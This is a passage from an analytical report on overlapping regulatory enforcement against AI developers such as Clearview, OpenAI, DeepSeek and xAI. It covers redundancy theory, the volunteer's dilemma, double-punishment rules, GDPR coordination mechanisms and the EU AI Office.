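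The Commission opened its Grok investigation a month after the visa bans, despite US pressure. It has issued no findings since then, which might reflect political caution, but its investigations of large platforms were often slow before 2025. There is no public evidence that the US government has intervened for Clearview in particular. Clearview had been ignoring European orders for years before Trump returned to office, so political support cannot explain why it began ignoring them.

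## Do several separate cases deter a developer better than one?

Several separate cases deter a developer better than one if each adds a loss that the developer cannot avoid. More authorities usually make it more likely that at least one will act, but an additional fine that nobody can collect costs the developer nothing. Separate cases also repeat work and prolong legal uncertainty, though they rarely impose contradictory duties.

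### The argument for overlap

In 1969 the American political scientist Martin Landau argued that overlap between agencies, which public administration scholars had long regarded as waste, could make government more reliable. He described a commercial airliner as "a very redundant system" and told of a pilot who landed safely despite a faulty rudder because other parts of the aircraft could compensate for it.

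The argument rests on arithmetic that Doran's *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy* (2011) takes from Landau's later work. If each system fails once in 100 times, two will fail together once in 10,000 times and three once in a million, but only if they fail independently.

When more regulators can act, it is less likely that nobody brings a case. Suppose that each authority independently has a 0.2 probability of acting against a developer. The chance that at least one acts is 20% with one authority, about 67% with five, and about 89% with ten (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The 0.2 is invented, but it is not far from the Clearview record, in which authorities in four of the EU's 27 member states (15%) issued an order that protected more than individual complainants.

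The 89% figure also assumes that the authorities act independently. Suppose instead that all ten learn about AI problems from the same newspapers, which report one problem in four. If the newspapers report a problem, each authority acts with probability 0.8. Otherwise, none acts. Each authority still acts 20% of the time, but the chance that at least one acts falls to about 25%.

Doran reports that Nancy Staudt and David Weisbach, two legal scholars who applied Landau's argument to American anti-poverty programmes, also warned that it works only if the risks of failure are independent. Landau's student Jonathan Bendor argued that a second agency can help even if it is not completely independent of the first. In the newspaper example, it helps only a little.

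The AI cases are more like the newspaper example than the airliner example. Italy's Garante opened its cases against both Clearview and OpenAI after reading press reports, and authorities on several continents responded to Grok within days of the first news stories. If the press misses a problem, ten authorities may miss it too. But one person's complaint started Canada's ChatGPT case, and one woman's request for her data started the Greek case against Clearview.

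Zachary Clopton's *Redundant Public-Private Enforcement* (2016) argues that overlapping enforcement may correct for errors, scarce resources and poor information if the enforcers are diverse. By that standard, an online safety regulator probably adds more to a privacy regulator's work than a second privacy regulator would, because it looks for different faults and has different powers.

### The volunteer's dilemma

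Landau's arithmetic treats an authority's chance of acting as fixed. But authorities can watch each other, and each may prefer that another pays for the case.

The sociologist Andreas Diekmann described this problem as a game in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985). Everyone benefits if at least one person volunteers, but only volunteers bear the burden. If everyone waits for someone else, no one volunteers and everyone loses.

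Applied to regulators, let *n* be the number of authorities, *b* the benefit to each of them if anyone acts, and *c* the cost of acting, which is smaller than *b*. Each authority decides without knowing what the others will do, and each waits with the same probability *q*. The chance that nobody acts follows in four steps:

1. An authority that acts gets *b* − *c*, whatever the others do.
2. An authority that waits gets *b* unless all the others wait too, so it can expect *b* × (1 − *q*ⁿ⁻¹).
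3. These two amounts must be equal. If acting paid better, every authority would act, and if waiting paid better, every authority would wait. So *q*ⁿ⁻¹ = *c*/*b*, which makes *q* equal to (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*n*−1)).
4. Nobody acts when all *n* authorities wait. The chance of that is *q*ⁿ, or (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n*−1)).

If acting costs a quarter of the benefit, so that *c*/*b* is 0.25, the results are:

| Number of authorities | Chance that a given authority acts | Chance that nobody acts |
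|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 75% | 6% |
| 5 | 29% | 18% |
| 10 | 14% | 21% |

A lone authority always acts, because the benefit exceeds the cost and nobody else will do it. As the group grows, each member relies more on the others, and this outweighs the gain from having more potential volunteers. The chance that nobody acts rises toward 25% but never exceeds it. Even in this pessimistic model, at least one of ten authorities brings a case about 79% of the time.

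The game has other solutions, in which one authority acts and the rest wait. Diekmann (1993) notes that groups usually cannot reach these without coordination, because nothing in the game determines who should volunteer. His examples of the game include punishing someone who breaks a norm.

Authorities can also see whether another has already acted, because they announce their investigations. Weesie (1994), in *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, analysed players who observe one another and must choose how long to wait. Each hopes that another will volunteer first, but delay harms them all. This version of the dilemma fits regulators better, and it predicts late cases as well as cases that are never brought.

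### Do authorities really wait for each other?

The dilemma assumes that one authority's action benefits all the others equally. That is true when a case leads to a worldwide change, such as the January 2026 restrictions on Grok. It is mostly untrue of the orders against Clearview, each of which applied only in one country. Greece's authority could not protect Greeks by waiting for Italy's order, so it had a reason to act whenever its own benefit exceeded its own cost. Authorities can share findings and technical evidence more easily than protection, so they may still be tempted to wait for another authority to investigate.

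Unlike Diekmann's volunteers, authorities also have legal duties. Under the GDPR, a data protection authority must handle complaints and investigate them to an appropriate extent. This makes a problem harder to ignore once somebody complains, but it doesn't guarantee a quick decision or a strong remedy. Austria took nearly two years to order the deletion of one man's data, and Poland opened a ChatGPT case in 2023 that has no publicly known ruling on the merits.

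Officials may also want credit. South Korea's privacy commission, for example, entered its DeepSeek case in a competition for good administration. Lemos and Minzner (2014) challenge the assumption that salaried public enforcers, who receive no share of what they recover, seek large awards only to deter wrongdoing. Large recoveries can also benefit the agency.

Credit reduces the net cost of acting. If *b* is 1, *c* is 0.25 and each authority gains credit worth 0.15 by acting, the net cost is 0.10. The chance that none of ten authorities acts then falls from 21% to 8%. If the credit is worth more than the cost, every authority acts.

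However, enforcers who want credit are drawn to cases that people have heard of. Dishman (2020), in *Enforcement Piggybacking and Multistate Actions*, argues that American enforcers often pursue the same large, wealthy companies instead of filling gaps in each other's work. The developer of a famous chatbot might therefore face too many cases, while an obscure supplier of equally harmful software faces none.

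Economic theory gives some support to each side. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) found that Landau's conclusion did not hold up well when agencies chose strategically how much effort to make. Liu, Wang and Yin (2022) studied enforcers who care about their own rewards and found that duplicated effort is worthwhile if the harm to society is large enough. That would presumably include sexual images of children, but probably not a missing Italian translation of a chatbot's terms.

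*Let George Do It* points out that groups overcome the volunteer's dilemma in practice. Several authorities acted against each of Clearview, OpenAI, DeepSeek and xAI, which suggests that waiting for others to act is not a serious problem in prominent cases. But we know of these examples because authorities acted. Where every authority waited, there is no decision to study, so nobody can say how often that happens.

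### Which penalties add to deterrence?

A developer deciding whether to break a rule has reason to care about how much it should expect to lose. For each authority, multiply the probability *p* that it acts successfully by the collectable penalty *F*. Expected deterrence *D* is the sum over all the authorities:

*D* = *p*₁*F*₁ + *p*₂*F*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*F*ₙ

Suppose ten authorities each have a 20% chance of acting, and each could collect a €5 million penalty. The developer's total expected penalty is €10 million. If breaking the rule would earn it €8 million, the ten authorities together deter it, but one authority alone does not, because the expected penalty is then only €1 million.

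If only one of the ten regulators can collect anything, the chance of at least one case is still 89%, but expected deterrence drops to €1 million. The other nine could raise their fines to €50 million each without changing the result, because they would still collect nothing. This is roughly what happened with Clearview, which has made no known payment toward its €95.7 million in EU fines.

A fine also deters less if a court might annul it. If the Garante had expected an even chance of successfully defending its €15 million fine against OpenAI, the fine would have been worth €7.5 million as a deterrent. The Rome court later annulled the whole fine.

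Separate penalties add up when regulators can reach a company's assets. Dishman describes how Deutsche Bank agreed in 2015 to pay more than $2.5 billion to American and British authorities for manipulating Libor, a benchmark interest rate. It then settled with 45 American state attorneys general for $220 million in 2017 and with private claimants for $240 million in 2018. These later settlements added about 18% to the first. Critics call this "piling on" when the total exceeds what the misconduct deserves.

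The expected total in fines does not depend on whether authorities act independently, although the chance that at least one of them acts does. In the newspaper example, the developer usually pays nothing, but one time in four it faces about eight fines of €5 million each, so the average is still €10 million.

This changes if the developer has little money. A company with only €15 million cannot lose €40 million, so in the newspaper example its expected loss falls below €4 million. With ten independent authorities, its expected loss would be about €9 million, because the fines would less often come all at once. Settlement talks in Clearview's American lawsuits suggest that it may be such a company.

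The formula covers only fines, but a developer should also count the customers it can lose to a block and the money it can spend on changes that an authority demands. Indonesia's block probably mattered more to xAI than a fine that Indonesia could not collect. Even an unpaid fine can deter local customers or, as in the Dutch case against Clearview, help to justify a later fine.

### Learning from earlier cases

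A second authority can often build its case with fewer resources than the first, because the first has already identified the witnesses, obtained the documents and discovered which defences the company will raise. In one American case, investors used findings by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the markets regulator, to revive a lawsuit that a court had dismissed. They won a settlement of $434 million, nearly fifty times the regulator's penalty, according to The Regulatory Review's *Private Actions Fill Public Gaps* (2025).

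The same reuse can discourage authorities from going first. Dishman calls it "piggybacking" when an enforcer joins or copies a case after another has paid for the investigation. This is another volunteer's dilemma, with evidence as the shared benefit. If every authority expects to borrow findings, fewer have a reason to produce them.

Copying can also spread mistakes. Suppose each of two authorities has a 10% chance of misunderstanding how a system works. If they investigate separately, they are both wrong 1% of the time. If the second adopts the first one's account, they are both wrong 10% of the time, and their agreement makes the mistake look well established.

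The authorities that pursued Clearview relied on much the same account of its technology and on similar readings of the GDPR's monitoring test. Clearview barely disputed that account, so a shared factual error seems unlikely. The legal reading is a greater risk, because if the EU's highest court rejected it, several national decisions would lose their main basis for jurisdiction at once.

Some evidence suggests that authorities checked matters for themselves. Italian and UK regulators reached different conclusions on whether Clearview had broken the rule on automated decisions, and Canadian investigators ran their own laboratory tests of ChatGPT. Retesting takes more resources than copying an earlier finding, but a later finding adds little assurance without it.

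### What do separate cases cost?

Investigators in several countries had to establish how Clearview's software works, and they mostly reached the same conclusions. Each authority still learned something about people in its own country, but one investigation of the software itself would have been enough. Canada's four privacy offices investigated ChatGPT jointly, partly to avoid this kind of repetition.

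Separate enforcement also burdens developers, including those that have done nothing wrong. Having more authorities raises the chance of a mistaken case as well as a justified one. If each of ten authorities has a 2% chance of wrongly opening a case, and they act independently, there is an 18% chance that at least one will. A large company can afford lawyers in ten countries, but a start-up may decide to stay out of some of them.

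Separate cases also make the law harder to predict. OpenAI's defence that it may train on public web pages without consent might succeed in Europe, but two Canadian provinces have already rejected it. Authorities sometimes add to the uncertainty by leaving questions to others. Italy passed the question of ChatGPT's accuracy to Ireland, which is not known to have decided it, so having one authority in charge does not guarantee a quick answer.

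A cautious developer might delay a launch until every authority is satisfied, which would tie its pace to the slowest one. If each of ten authorities independently had a 20% chance of raising an objection before launch, the chance of at least one objection would be 89%. The cases against the four developers offer little evidence of such delays, because all four developers released their products before they faced regulators. The clearest interruption was Italy's block of ChatGPT.

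### Can the EU punish a company twice?

EU law limits repeated punishment through a principle called *ne bis in idem*, Latin for "not twice for the same thing". Once a court or authority within the EU has finally convicted or acquitted someone, Article 50 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights bars a second criminal trial or punishment for the same offence. The rule can cover a regulator's fine even if it is classed as administrative under national law, depending on whether the fine is meant to punish and how severe it can be.

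Two conditions must be met. There must be a final decision on the merits, and the other proceedings must concern the same company and identical facts. Similar facts are not enough. The legal labels the two authorities use for the offence do not matter.

In 2011 Belgium's postal regulator fined the postal company bpost €2.3 million over discounts that it considered discriminatory. The country's competition authority fined the company almost €37.4 million in 2012 over the same discounts, and a Brussels court later annulled the first fine. In its 2022 bpost judgment, the EU's highest court allowed such double proceedings under strict conditions (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Duplication of proceedings and penalties of a criminal nature in competition law*, 2022). The company must be able to foresee the double proceedings, the authorities must coordinate and act close together in time,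 and the total punishment must fit the offence.

The **Nordzucker** case, decided the same day, involved authorities in two countries. Germany's competition authority had fined the sugar producer Südzucker €195.5 million over a cartel, and its decision mentioned a telephone call about the Austrian market. Austria's authority then sought a fine based partly on the same call. The court held that Austria could proceed unless the German decision had gone beyond mentioning Austria and made a finding about the cartel's aim or effect there.

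The **Volkswagen** case extended the rule to consumer law. In August 2016 Italy's AGCM fined the carmaker €5 million for selling and advertising diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests. While Volkswagen was appealing that fine, German prosecutors fined it €1 billion over the same software. Volkswagen paid the German fine and gave up its right to appeal, so the German decision became final in June 2018, before the Italian one.

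In *Volkswagen Group Italia and Volkswagen Aktiengesellschaft* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a final decision can defeat an earlier fine if that fine is still under appeal. It left the Italian court to decide whether the facts in the two cases were identical. Poor supervision in Germany is different from misleading advertising in Italy, but the German prosecutors had counted Italian sales when calculating the profit that Volkswagen had to give up.

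If the facts were identical, Italy could keep its fine only under three conditions: the combined burden must not be excessive, clear rules must make the double proceedings predictable, and the authorities must have coordinated sufficiently and acted close together in time. Italy's €5 million fine was only 0.5% of the German one, so the burden was not the problem. But the two authorities apparently had not coordinated at all. The court accepted that coordinating across borders is difficult but did not accept that as an excuse.

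This rule gives a company a reason to settle quickly with a lenient authority and then use the settlement against stricter ones. The European Commission raised that risk, but the court saw no sign of it in Volkswagen's case, where the company had accepted a €1 billion fine.

No court appears to have applied the rule to the EU fines against Clearview. Each authority dealt with people in its own country, as in Nordzucker, so the fines would probably survive a challenge. Clearview could reply that it built one database with one piece of software, so the facts are inseparable. The rule would help Clearview less against orders to delete data, because measures that only repair the harm do not count as punishment.

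The investigations into X over Grok look more like the bpost case, because the Commission and Ireland's privacy regulator are examining related conduct under different laws. If both fined X over identical facts, they would have to show that they had coordinated. The rule against repeated punishment applies only to the same company, so X could not normally use it to protect xAI.

### Why countries outside the EU can punish again

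The Charter binds EU member states only when they are applying EU law, and its Article 50 refers to a final decision "within the Union". A South Korean fine therefore does not prevent an Italian one, and the Charter does not bind South Korea. Both countries fined OpenAI for failing to report the March 2023 leak properly. Britain has been outside this system since Brexit.

National law may still require the combined fines to be fair, and regulators can choose to take foreign fines into account. But without a shared rule, a developer cannot count on this.

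### A US order to keep what Europeans had deleted

The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. They argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around paywalls might delete their conversations to hide it. On 13 May 2025, a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep all output records it would otherwise delete, even when a user or a privacy law required deletion (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang, 2025).

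Campbell (2026) explains that the GDPR, by contrast, gives people a right to erasure and forbids companies to keep identifiable data for longer than necessary. Suppose someone in Berlin deleted a conversation on 20 May 2025. OpenAI would normally have erased it within 30 days, as European law appeared to require, but the American order required OpenAI to keep it.

OpenAI had two possible ways to obey the court without breaking the GDPR. The first was the GDPR's exception for data that a company needs for legal claims, since OpenAI was defending itself in a lawsuit. But the exception covers only what is necessary, and OpenAI (2025) told the court that the news organisations had implicitly conceded that at least 99.994% of the data was irrelevant to their claims. The second was to make the conversations anonymous, which Wang had asked about in January, but that is difficult when people type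 names and private details into them. No European authority appears to have ruled on whether OpenAI broke the GDPR by obeying.

OpenAI objected that the order would take months of engineering work and override the choices of hundreds of millions of users. It relied mainly on American proportionality rules, under which courts weigh the cost of keeping evidence against its usefulness. These rules work better for engineering costs than for privacy. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Case Amplifies Legal Tension Between Discovery, Privacy* quotes a former magistrate judge as saying that asking how much a privacy right is worth is "a very odd question".

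A district judge refused on 26 June to lift the order (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data in IP Suit*, 2025), and OpenAI complied with it. On its website, OpenAI did not directly answer whether the order violated the GDPR, but said it had to follow the law (*How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands*, 2025). The order covered users of the free and standard paid versions, but not business customers on some plans.

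The two sides agreed to end OpenAI's ongoing duty to preserve records as of 26 September, after about four and a half months. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) also let OpenAI stop keeping most of the records it had saved from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. OpenAI must still preserve the records of accounts linked to a list of web domains, including Spanish and British ones, wherever the users are, so a small part of the conflict may remain.

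Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, conclude that American courts will not accept a conflict with privacy law as a sufficient reason to delete evidence. They advise companies to build systems that can pause deletion by region. Such a system would not have resolved the conflict in May 2025, because the order then covered every region, but it would have made the later European exemption easier to carry out.

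### Are such conflicts common?

The American order came from a private lawsuit and not from a regulator. Among the published orders against the four developers, none appears to require something that another forbids. Most of the differences are easier to live with:

| Relationship between demands | Example | Can the developer satisfy both? |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Australia, Italy, the UK, Greece and France told Clearview to stop collecting residents' data and delete it | Yes |
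| Different demands | Italy wanted age checks for ChatGPT; Canada wanted clearer data exports | Yes |
| Stricter and looser rules | British Columbia requires consent for training; European law may not | Yes, by following the stricter rule |
| One authority bans what another regulates | Italy's Garante barred DeepSeek from processing residents' data; the AGCM accepted its plan for Italian warnings | Probably only by leaving Italy |
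| True conflict | A New York court told OpenAI to keep data that European users had a right to erase | No, unless an exception applies |

DeepSeek's position in Italy came closest to a conflict between regulators, although closing the service there would have made the warnings unnecessary.

Complying with every country's orders can be hard even when it is possible. Following the strictest rule everywhere may force a developer to give up something that most countries allow, and separate local versions have their own drawbacks. Clearview struggles to sort faces by country, so it can find even identical orders hard to obey, but a single order would have caused the same difficulty.

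True conflicts are most likely when one body wants evidence preserved and another wants personal data erased. The European Commission's order that X keep its internal documents about Grok could create one. If those documents include altered photographs, the people pictured might ask X to delete them. X could remove the photographs from public view and keep a restricted copy for investigators, but the people pictured might reasonably object even to that.

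## Does coordination between authorities work better?

Coordination works better than separate action for gathering evidence and for making one demand across a large market. But it is often slower, and in Europe it has not yet produced a ruling on whether OpenAI trained ChatGPT lawfully. The closest form of coordination, a single decision for the whole EU, depends on one authority's priorities and one country's courts.

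### Joint statements and networks

In the loosest form of coordination, authorities publish a shared text but don't issue an order. In August 2023, twelve data protection authorities, including those of the UK, Canada and Australia, published a joint statement on scraping. They told social media companies that privacy law usually still covers information people post publicly, and that platforms must protect it from unlawful scraping. In October 2024, after talks with some of the companies, a larger group added in a second statement that platforms must also follow privacy law when they train AI on their own users' posts.

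In February 2026, about 60 authorities issued a joint statement on AI-generated images of real people. They asked developers for safeguards against misuse, a quick way to get images removed and extra protection for children. xAI had restricted Grok more than a month earlier, so the statement could not have caused those restrictions. Developers can learn from the statement what authorities on several continents expect before any of them opens a case, but nobody can fine a company for ignoring it.

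Online safety regulators from Australia, Fiji, Ireland and the UK founded the Global Online Safety Regulators Network in 2022, and others have since joined. Members compare experiences and publish common positions, but the network cannot investigate anyone. Ofcom and Australia's eSafety Commissioner both belong to it, and each still handled Grok under its own country's law.

### The ChatGPT task force

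The EDPB created its ChatGPT task force in April 2023, when OpenAI had no EU office and therefore no lead authority. Every EU data protection authority took part, according to the law firm William Fry's *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB*. The task force's mandate let it share information and coordinate but not decide cases.

Members wrote a common questionnaire for OpenAI, which saved each authority from writing its own and made the answers easier to compare. Their report of May 2024 divided ChatGPT's use of personal data into stages, from scraping to training on users' prompts. They accepted that legitimate interests might justify scraping if a developer took precautions, such as excluding some sources and removing personal details before training. They also concluded that OpenAI could not pass its legal duties on to users through its terms and conditions.

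The task force was firmest on accuracy. It concluded that OpenAI's warnings about false answers were useful but "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024). It did not specify what would be sufficient or decide whether OpenAI's scraping was lawful. Its views were preliminary and left each authority free to reach its own conclusion, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *EDPB report on the work of the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024).

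On 11 February 2025, the Board's members agreed to extend the task force's scope to AI enforcement in general and to use it to coordinate on DeepSeek, according to the minutes of the EDPB's *102nd Plenary meeting* (2025). They also decided to create a quick response team for urgent cases, on the understanding that it would not limit any authority's power to act.

Italy had restricted DeepSeek 12 days earlier. A Board spokesperson said several authorities had started actions and more might follow, according to Insurance Journal's *DeepSeek May Face Further Regulatory Actions, EU Privacy Watchdog Says* (2025). Four months later, Berlin's authority worked with three other German states, not the whole Board, when it contacted Apple and Google. No joint European decision on DeepSeek appears to be public.

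### One inquiry, two decisions

The UK and Australian authorities went further in their joint investigation of Clearview. They already had a memorandum of understanding that let them share confidential information, and both belonged to an international arrangement for cooperation on privacy cases. From July 2020 they used both agreements to build one body of evidence about how Clearview scraped and processed images of faces.

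They then had to act separately, because neither could issue a decision binding in the other's country. Their powers differed too. Australia's commissioner could order Clearview to delete data but would have needed a court to impose a fine, whereas the UK's ICO could do both itself. Australia's order came after 16 months and the ICO's fine after 22.

The British and Australian regulators probably saved time by establishing the facts together, but Clearview hardly disputed them. Its long British appeal concerns whether UK law applies to the company, which Australian evidence cannot settle. Canada's joint inquiry into ChatGPT had the same limit, because each office applied its own law.

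### How the one-stop-shop reaches a decision

The GDPR's one-stop-shop avoids that split by applying one law and producing one decision. A case goes through these steps:

1. The authority in the country of the company's main EU establishment becomes the lead, and other affected authorities join the case.
2. The lead authority investigates and writes a draft decision.
3. The other authorities have four weeks to raise a "relevant and reasoned objection", for example that the draft overlooks a violation or proposes the wrong remedy.
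4. If the lead accepts an objection, it revises the draft and gives the others two more weeks. If it does not, it must send the dispute to the EDPB.
5. The Board settles the dispute by a two-thirds majority, normally within one month or, in complex cases, two. If it cannot reach that majority, a simple majority is enough.
6. The lead authority adopts a final decision that follows the Board's ruling. The company can challenge it in the lead country's courts.

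National authorities can still act without waiting for the lead authority when people's rights need urgent protection. Their measures apply only in their own territory and last up to three months, but they can also ask the Board for an urgent binding decision. Norway used both options against Meta, the owner of Facebook, in 2023. It temporarily banned Meta from relying on a contract or legitimate interests to use personal data for targeted advertising, and the Board then told Ireland to extend the ban across the European Economic Area. So Italy could still restrict ChatGPT in an emergency, but only for up to three months unless the Board agreed to more.

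### What followed OpenAI's move to Ireland

OpenAI's choice of Ireland made the country's Data Protection Commission the lead authority for new cross-border GDPR cases against the company from 15 February 2024. The same regulator is the lead authority for Google, Apple, Meta and TikTok. ITPro's *OpenAI’s Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny* describes the purpose of the move as avoiding separate action by each national regulator.

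The commission has supervised OpenAI since then, but it has not announced a formal inquiry into how the company trains its models. Before OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, a feature that carries out tasks for users, the commission reviewed its privacy assessment and asked for a technical demonstration. It got OpenAI to give users clearer information before the EU launch in July 2025, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026).

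That is a real result, and it came before the product reached Europeans, but it leaves unresolved the questions that Italy and other countries passed to Ireland, including whether ChatGPT's false statements about people break the accuracy rule. The commission can investigate AI training when it chooses to. In April 2025 it opened an inquiry into X's use of public posts to train Grok, and it was still gathering information at the end of the year, according to the Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

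### Deadlines from 2027

The GDPR sets deadlines for other authorities to respond to a draft decision, but none for the lead authority to write one. Regulation 2025/2518, which the EU adopted in November 2025, adds a deadline that applies from 2 April 2027. The lead authority will normally have 15 months to submit a draft, with up to 12 more for complex cases. Simple cases can follow a shorter procedure with a 12-month limit.

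The regulation also requires the lead authority to share a summary of the main issues early, so other authorities can disagree about the scope of a case before the lead has spent years on it. It sets common rules for which complaints are admissible and gives both complainants and companies a right to be heard.

These deadlines would have mattered in Ireland's TikTok case. The commission opened that inquiry on 14 September 2021 (Mulcahy, 2025, *Tiktok Technology Limited & Anor v Data Protection Commission*). Even the longest period, 27 months, would have required a draft by December 2023, but the final decision came in April 2025. The new rules do not shorten court appeals, however, and they do not help with a company like Clearview that has no lead authority.

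### The EU's AI Office

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission alone enforces the rules for companies that develop general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of task and which other companies can build into their own products. The Commission acts through its AI Office, and no national authority has to draft a decision for the others to approve.

Since August 2025, developers have had to document their models, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

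The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It can now:

- demand documents from a developer
- test a model
- order changes to it
- restrict it or withdraw it from the EU market
- fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. No fine under these powers appears to be public, which is unsurprising after four months.

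The AI Office also supervises many AI systems, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own model. National authorities remain responsible for data protection and for most other AI systems, including those that employers use to select job applicants. OpenAI therefore answers to the AI Office for the safety of its models and to Ireland's data protection regulator for its use of personal data.

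Central enforcement removes one weakness of the one-stop-shop, because it does not depend on where a company has its offices. DeepSeek would be subject to the AI Office even if it never opened an EU subsidiary. However, the Commission also negotiates trade with the United States, so it may be more exposed to political pressure than an independent privacy regulator.

### Time and results

| Form | Example | Time taken | Result |
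|---|---|---|---|
| Joint statement | Scraping, 2023 and 2024 | No case to decide | Shared expectations; no order |
| Task force | ChatGPT, EU | 13 months to its report | Preliminary common views |
| Joint inquiry, separate decisions | Clearview, UK and Australia | 16 and 22 months | Two deletion orders and one fine |
| Joint inquiry, one report | ChatGPT, Canada | 37 months | Shared facts, three different outcomes |
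| One-stop-shop | TikTok, Ireland | 43 months | €530m fine and a transfer ban that a court sent back |
| Central enforcement | AI Office, EU | Powers began in August 2026 | No fine public |
| Acting alone | ChatGPT, Italy | 10 days to the first order | Four-week block; later fine annulled |

The tighter forms of coordination took longer, but the difference is smaller than it looks in the table, because Italy's ten days led to a temporary order, while the Irish and Canadian periods ended in full findings. An authority working alone can also be slow. Austria's spent nearly two years on one man's complaint about Clearview.

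### What one decision can achieve

The main advantage of a single authority is leverage. When a lead authority threatens to stop a service, the company risks losing the whole EU market, rather than just one country's, as it would if Greece made the threat alone. The company also has only one set of demands to meet.

The professional network LinkedIn shows how this can work before a product causes harm. In March 2025, LinkedIn told the Irish commission that it planned to train AI on its European members' data from November. The Data Protection Commission objected to parts of the plan, and LinkedIn then:

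- explained the training and the opt-out more clearly
- reduced the amount of data and the period it came from
- strengthened its measures to keep out data from users under 18
- added filters for sensitive pages and groups, including trade union content.

LinkedIn also had to report on its safeguards within five months of starting. Italy took up similar issues with OpenAI only after ChatGPT had been public for four months. Even so, the commission has not approved LinkedIn's training or found it lawful, so other developers have no ruling to rely on.

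Shared decisions can be stricter than the lead authority wanted. In July 2022, Ireland's regulator, the lead authority for Meta, proposed ordering the company to stop sending Europeans' Facebook data to the United States, but without a fine. Other authorities objected, and in 2023 the EDPB required a fine, which came to €1.2 billion.

### What it costs to depend on one authority

Delays at the Irish commission hold up cases for the whole EU. In 2018, one person asked Meta for data that its download tools did not provide. The commission did not issue a preliminary draft decision on Meta's refusal until October 2025. Meta challenged the draft in court and lost in May 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Meta loses High Court challenge to possible €430m fine* (2026). The judge accepted that an inquiry into a single complaint can lead to orders about a company's general practices, so the eventual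 decision could help many people, but it will come more than seven years after the request.

Limited resources are part of the reason. The commission had 295 staff at the end of 2025 and a budget of about €29 million for the year. It had to supervise many of the world's largest technology companies as well as Irish hospitals, schools and shops, and new cases rose by 45% that year.

The Next Web's *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok's China data-transfer ban* reports that critics have long accused Ireland's Data Protection Commission of being too lenient on the companies it oversees. The €4.04 billion in fines it has imposed since 2018 is strong evidence against that, although a fine reaches the Irish treasury only after a court has confirmed it. Criticism of the commission's priorities is harder to dismiss. Of the 208 cross-border complaints it concluded in 2025, 163 ended in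 amicable resolutions and only six in formal decisions. An amicable resolution may suit the person who complained, but it gives other authorities no legal finding to build on.

When one authority investigates for all the others, they can also all end up relying on the same mistake. During the TikTok inquiry, the company maintained that staff in China could view Europeans' data remotely but that it stored none there. The commission relied on that account in the draft it sent to the other authorities. TikTok then admitted in April 2025 that it had stored some of the data on Chinese servers, and the commission had to open a second inquiry into the storage in July.

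### What happened when a court rejected the TikTok ban

TikTok's case tests the fear that one failure in court can undo the result for the whole EU. Ireland's Data Protection Commission found that TikTok had not shown that Europeans' data was adequately protected from access in China, and had not told users clearly where their data went. The other authorities agreed with these findings. In April 2025 the commission fined TikTok €530 million and ordered it to suspend data transfers to China unless it complied with the GDPR within six months.

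The ban never took effect. Ireland's High Court paused it in November 2025, reasoning that the risk to users was limited and temporary while TikTok's losses would be almost impossible to quantify, according to RTÉ. Irish Legal News' *High Court* reports that TikTok had to notify its users of the commission's decision and do what it could to have its appeal heard by March 2026. The Supreme Court rejected the commission's challenge to the pause.

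On 3 June 2026, the High Court upheld both findings against TikTok but cancelled the order to suspend transfers and bring them into line with the law. *The TikTok Decision* (2026), by the law firm Arthur Cox, describes two errors by the commission, which had refused to consider a third expert opinion on Chinese law and had not explained why TikTok's new privacy measures did not justify a milder order. The court told the commission to reconsider the remedy. It also upheld the commission's right to fine TikTok but left the amount to a further judgment.

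The failure undid the ban but not the whole decision, and part of the ruling strengthens the regulators' position. The court held that an authority does not have to investigate a foreign country's laws itself; it only has to show that the company's own assessment was inadequate. Berlin made a similar argument when it objected that DeepSeek had not shown that data was safe in China. The Irish judgment does not bind German courts, but it gives Berlin's argument some support.

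The result was still poor for users. Almost five years after the inquiry began, TikTok could continue the transfers from every EU country because of two errors in one authority's reasoning. At the end of June, the commission said it would decide on its next step "in the coming period" (The News International's *TikTok liability upheld while data transfer ban faces regulatory review* (2026)). No replacement order appears to be public.

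Separate national bans would have spread this risk without necessarily protecting more people. Suppose that any ban has a 70% chance of surviving in court. A single ban for ten countries has a 70% chance of protecting all ten and a 30% chance of protecting none. Ten separate bans would also protect seven countries on average, but if the courts ruled independently, the chance of protecting none would be only about 6 in a million.

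Real courts would not rule independently of one another, because they would interpret the same GDPR and could refer questions to the same EU court. But in the TikTok case, one authority made both errors by failing to deal properly with the company's evidence, and another authority might not have made them. However, a single decision is easier to correct, because the commission can fix its reasoning once and issue a new order for the whole EU, whereas ten authorities with the same flaw would each have to do so.
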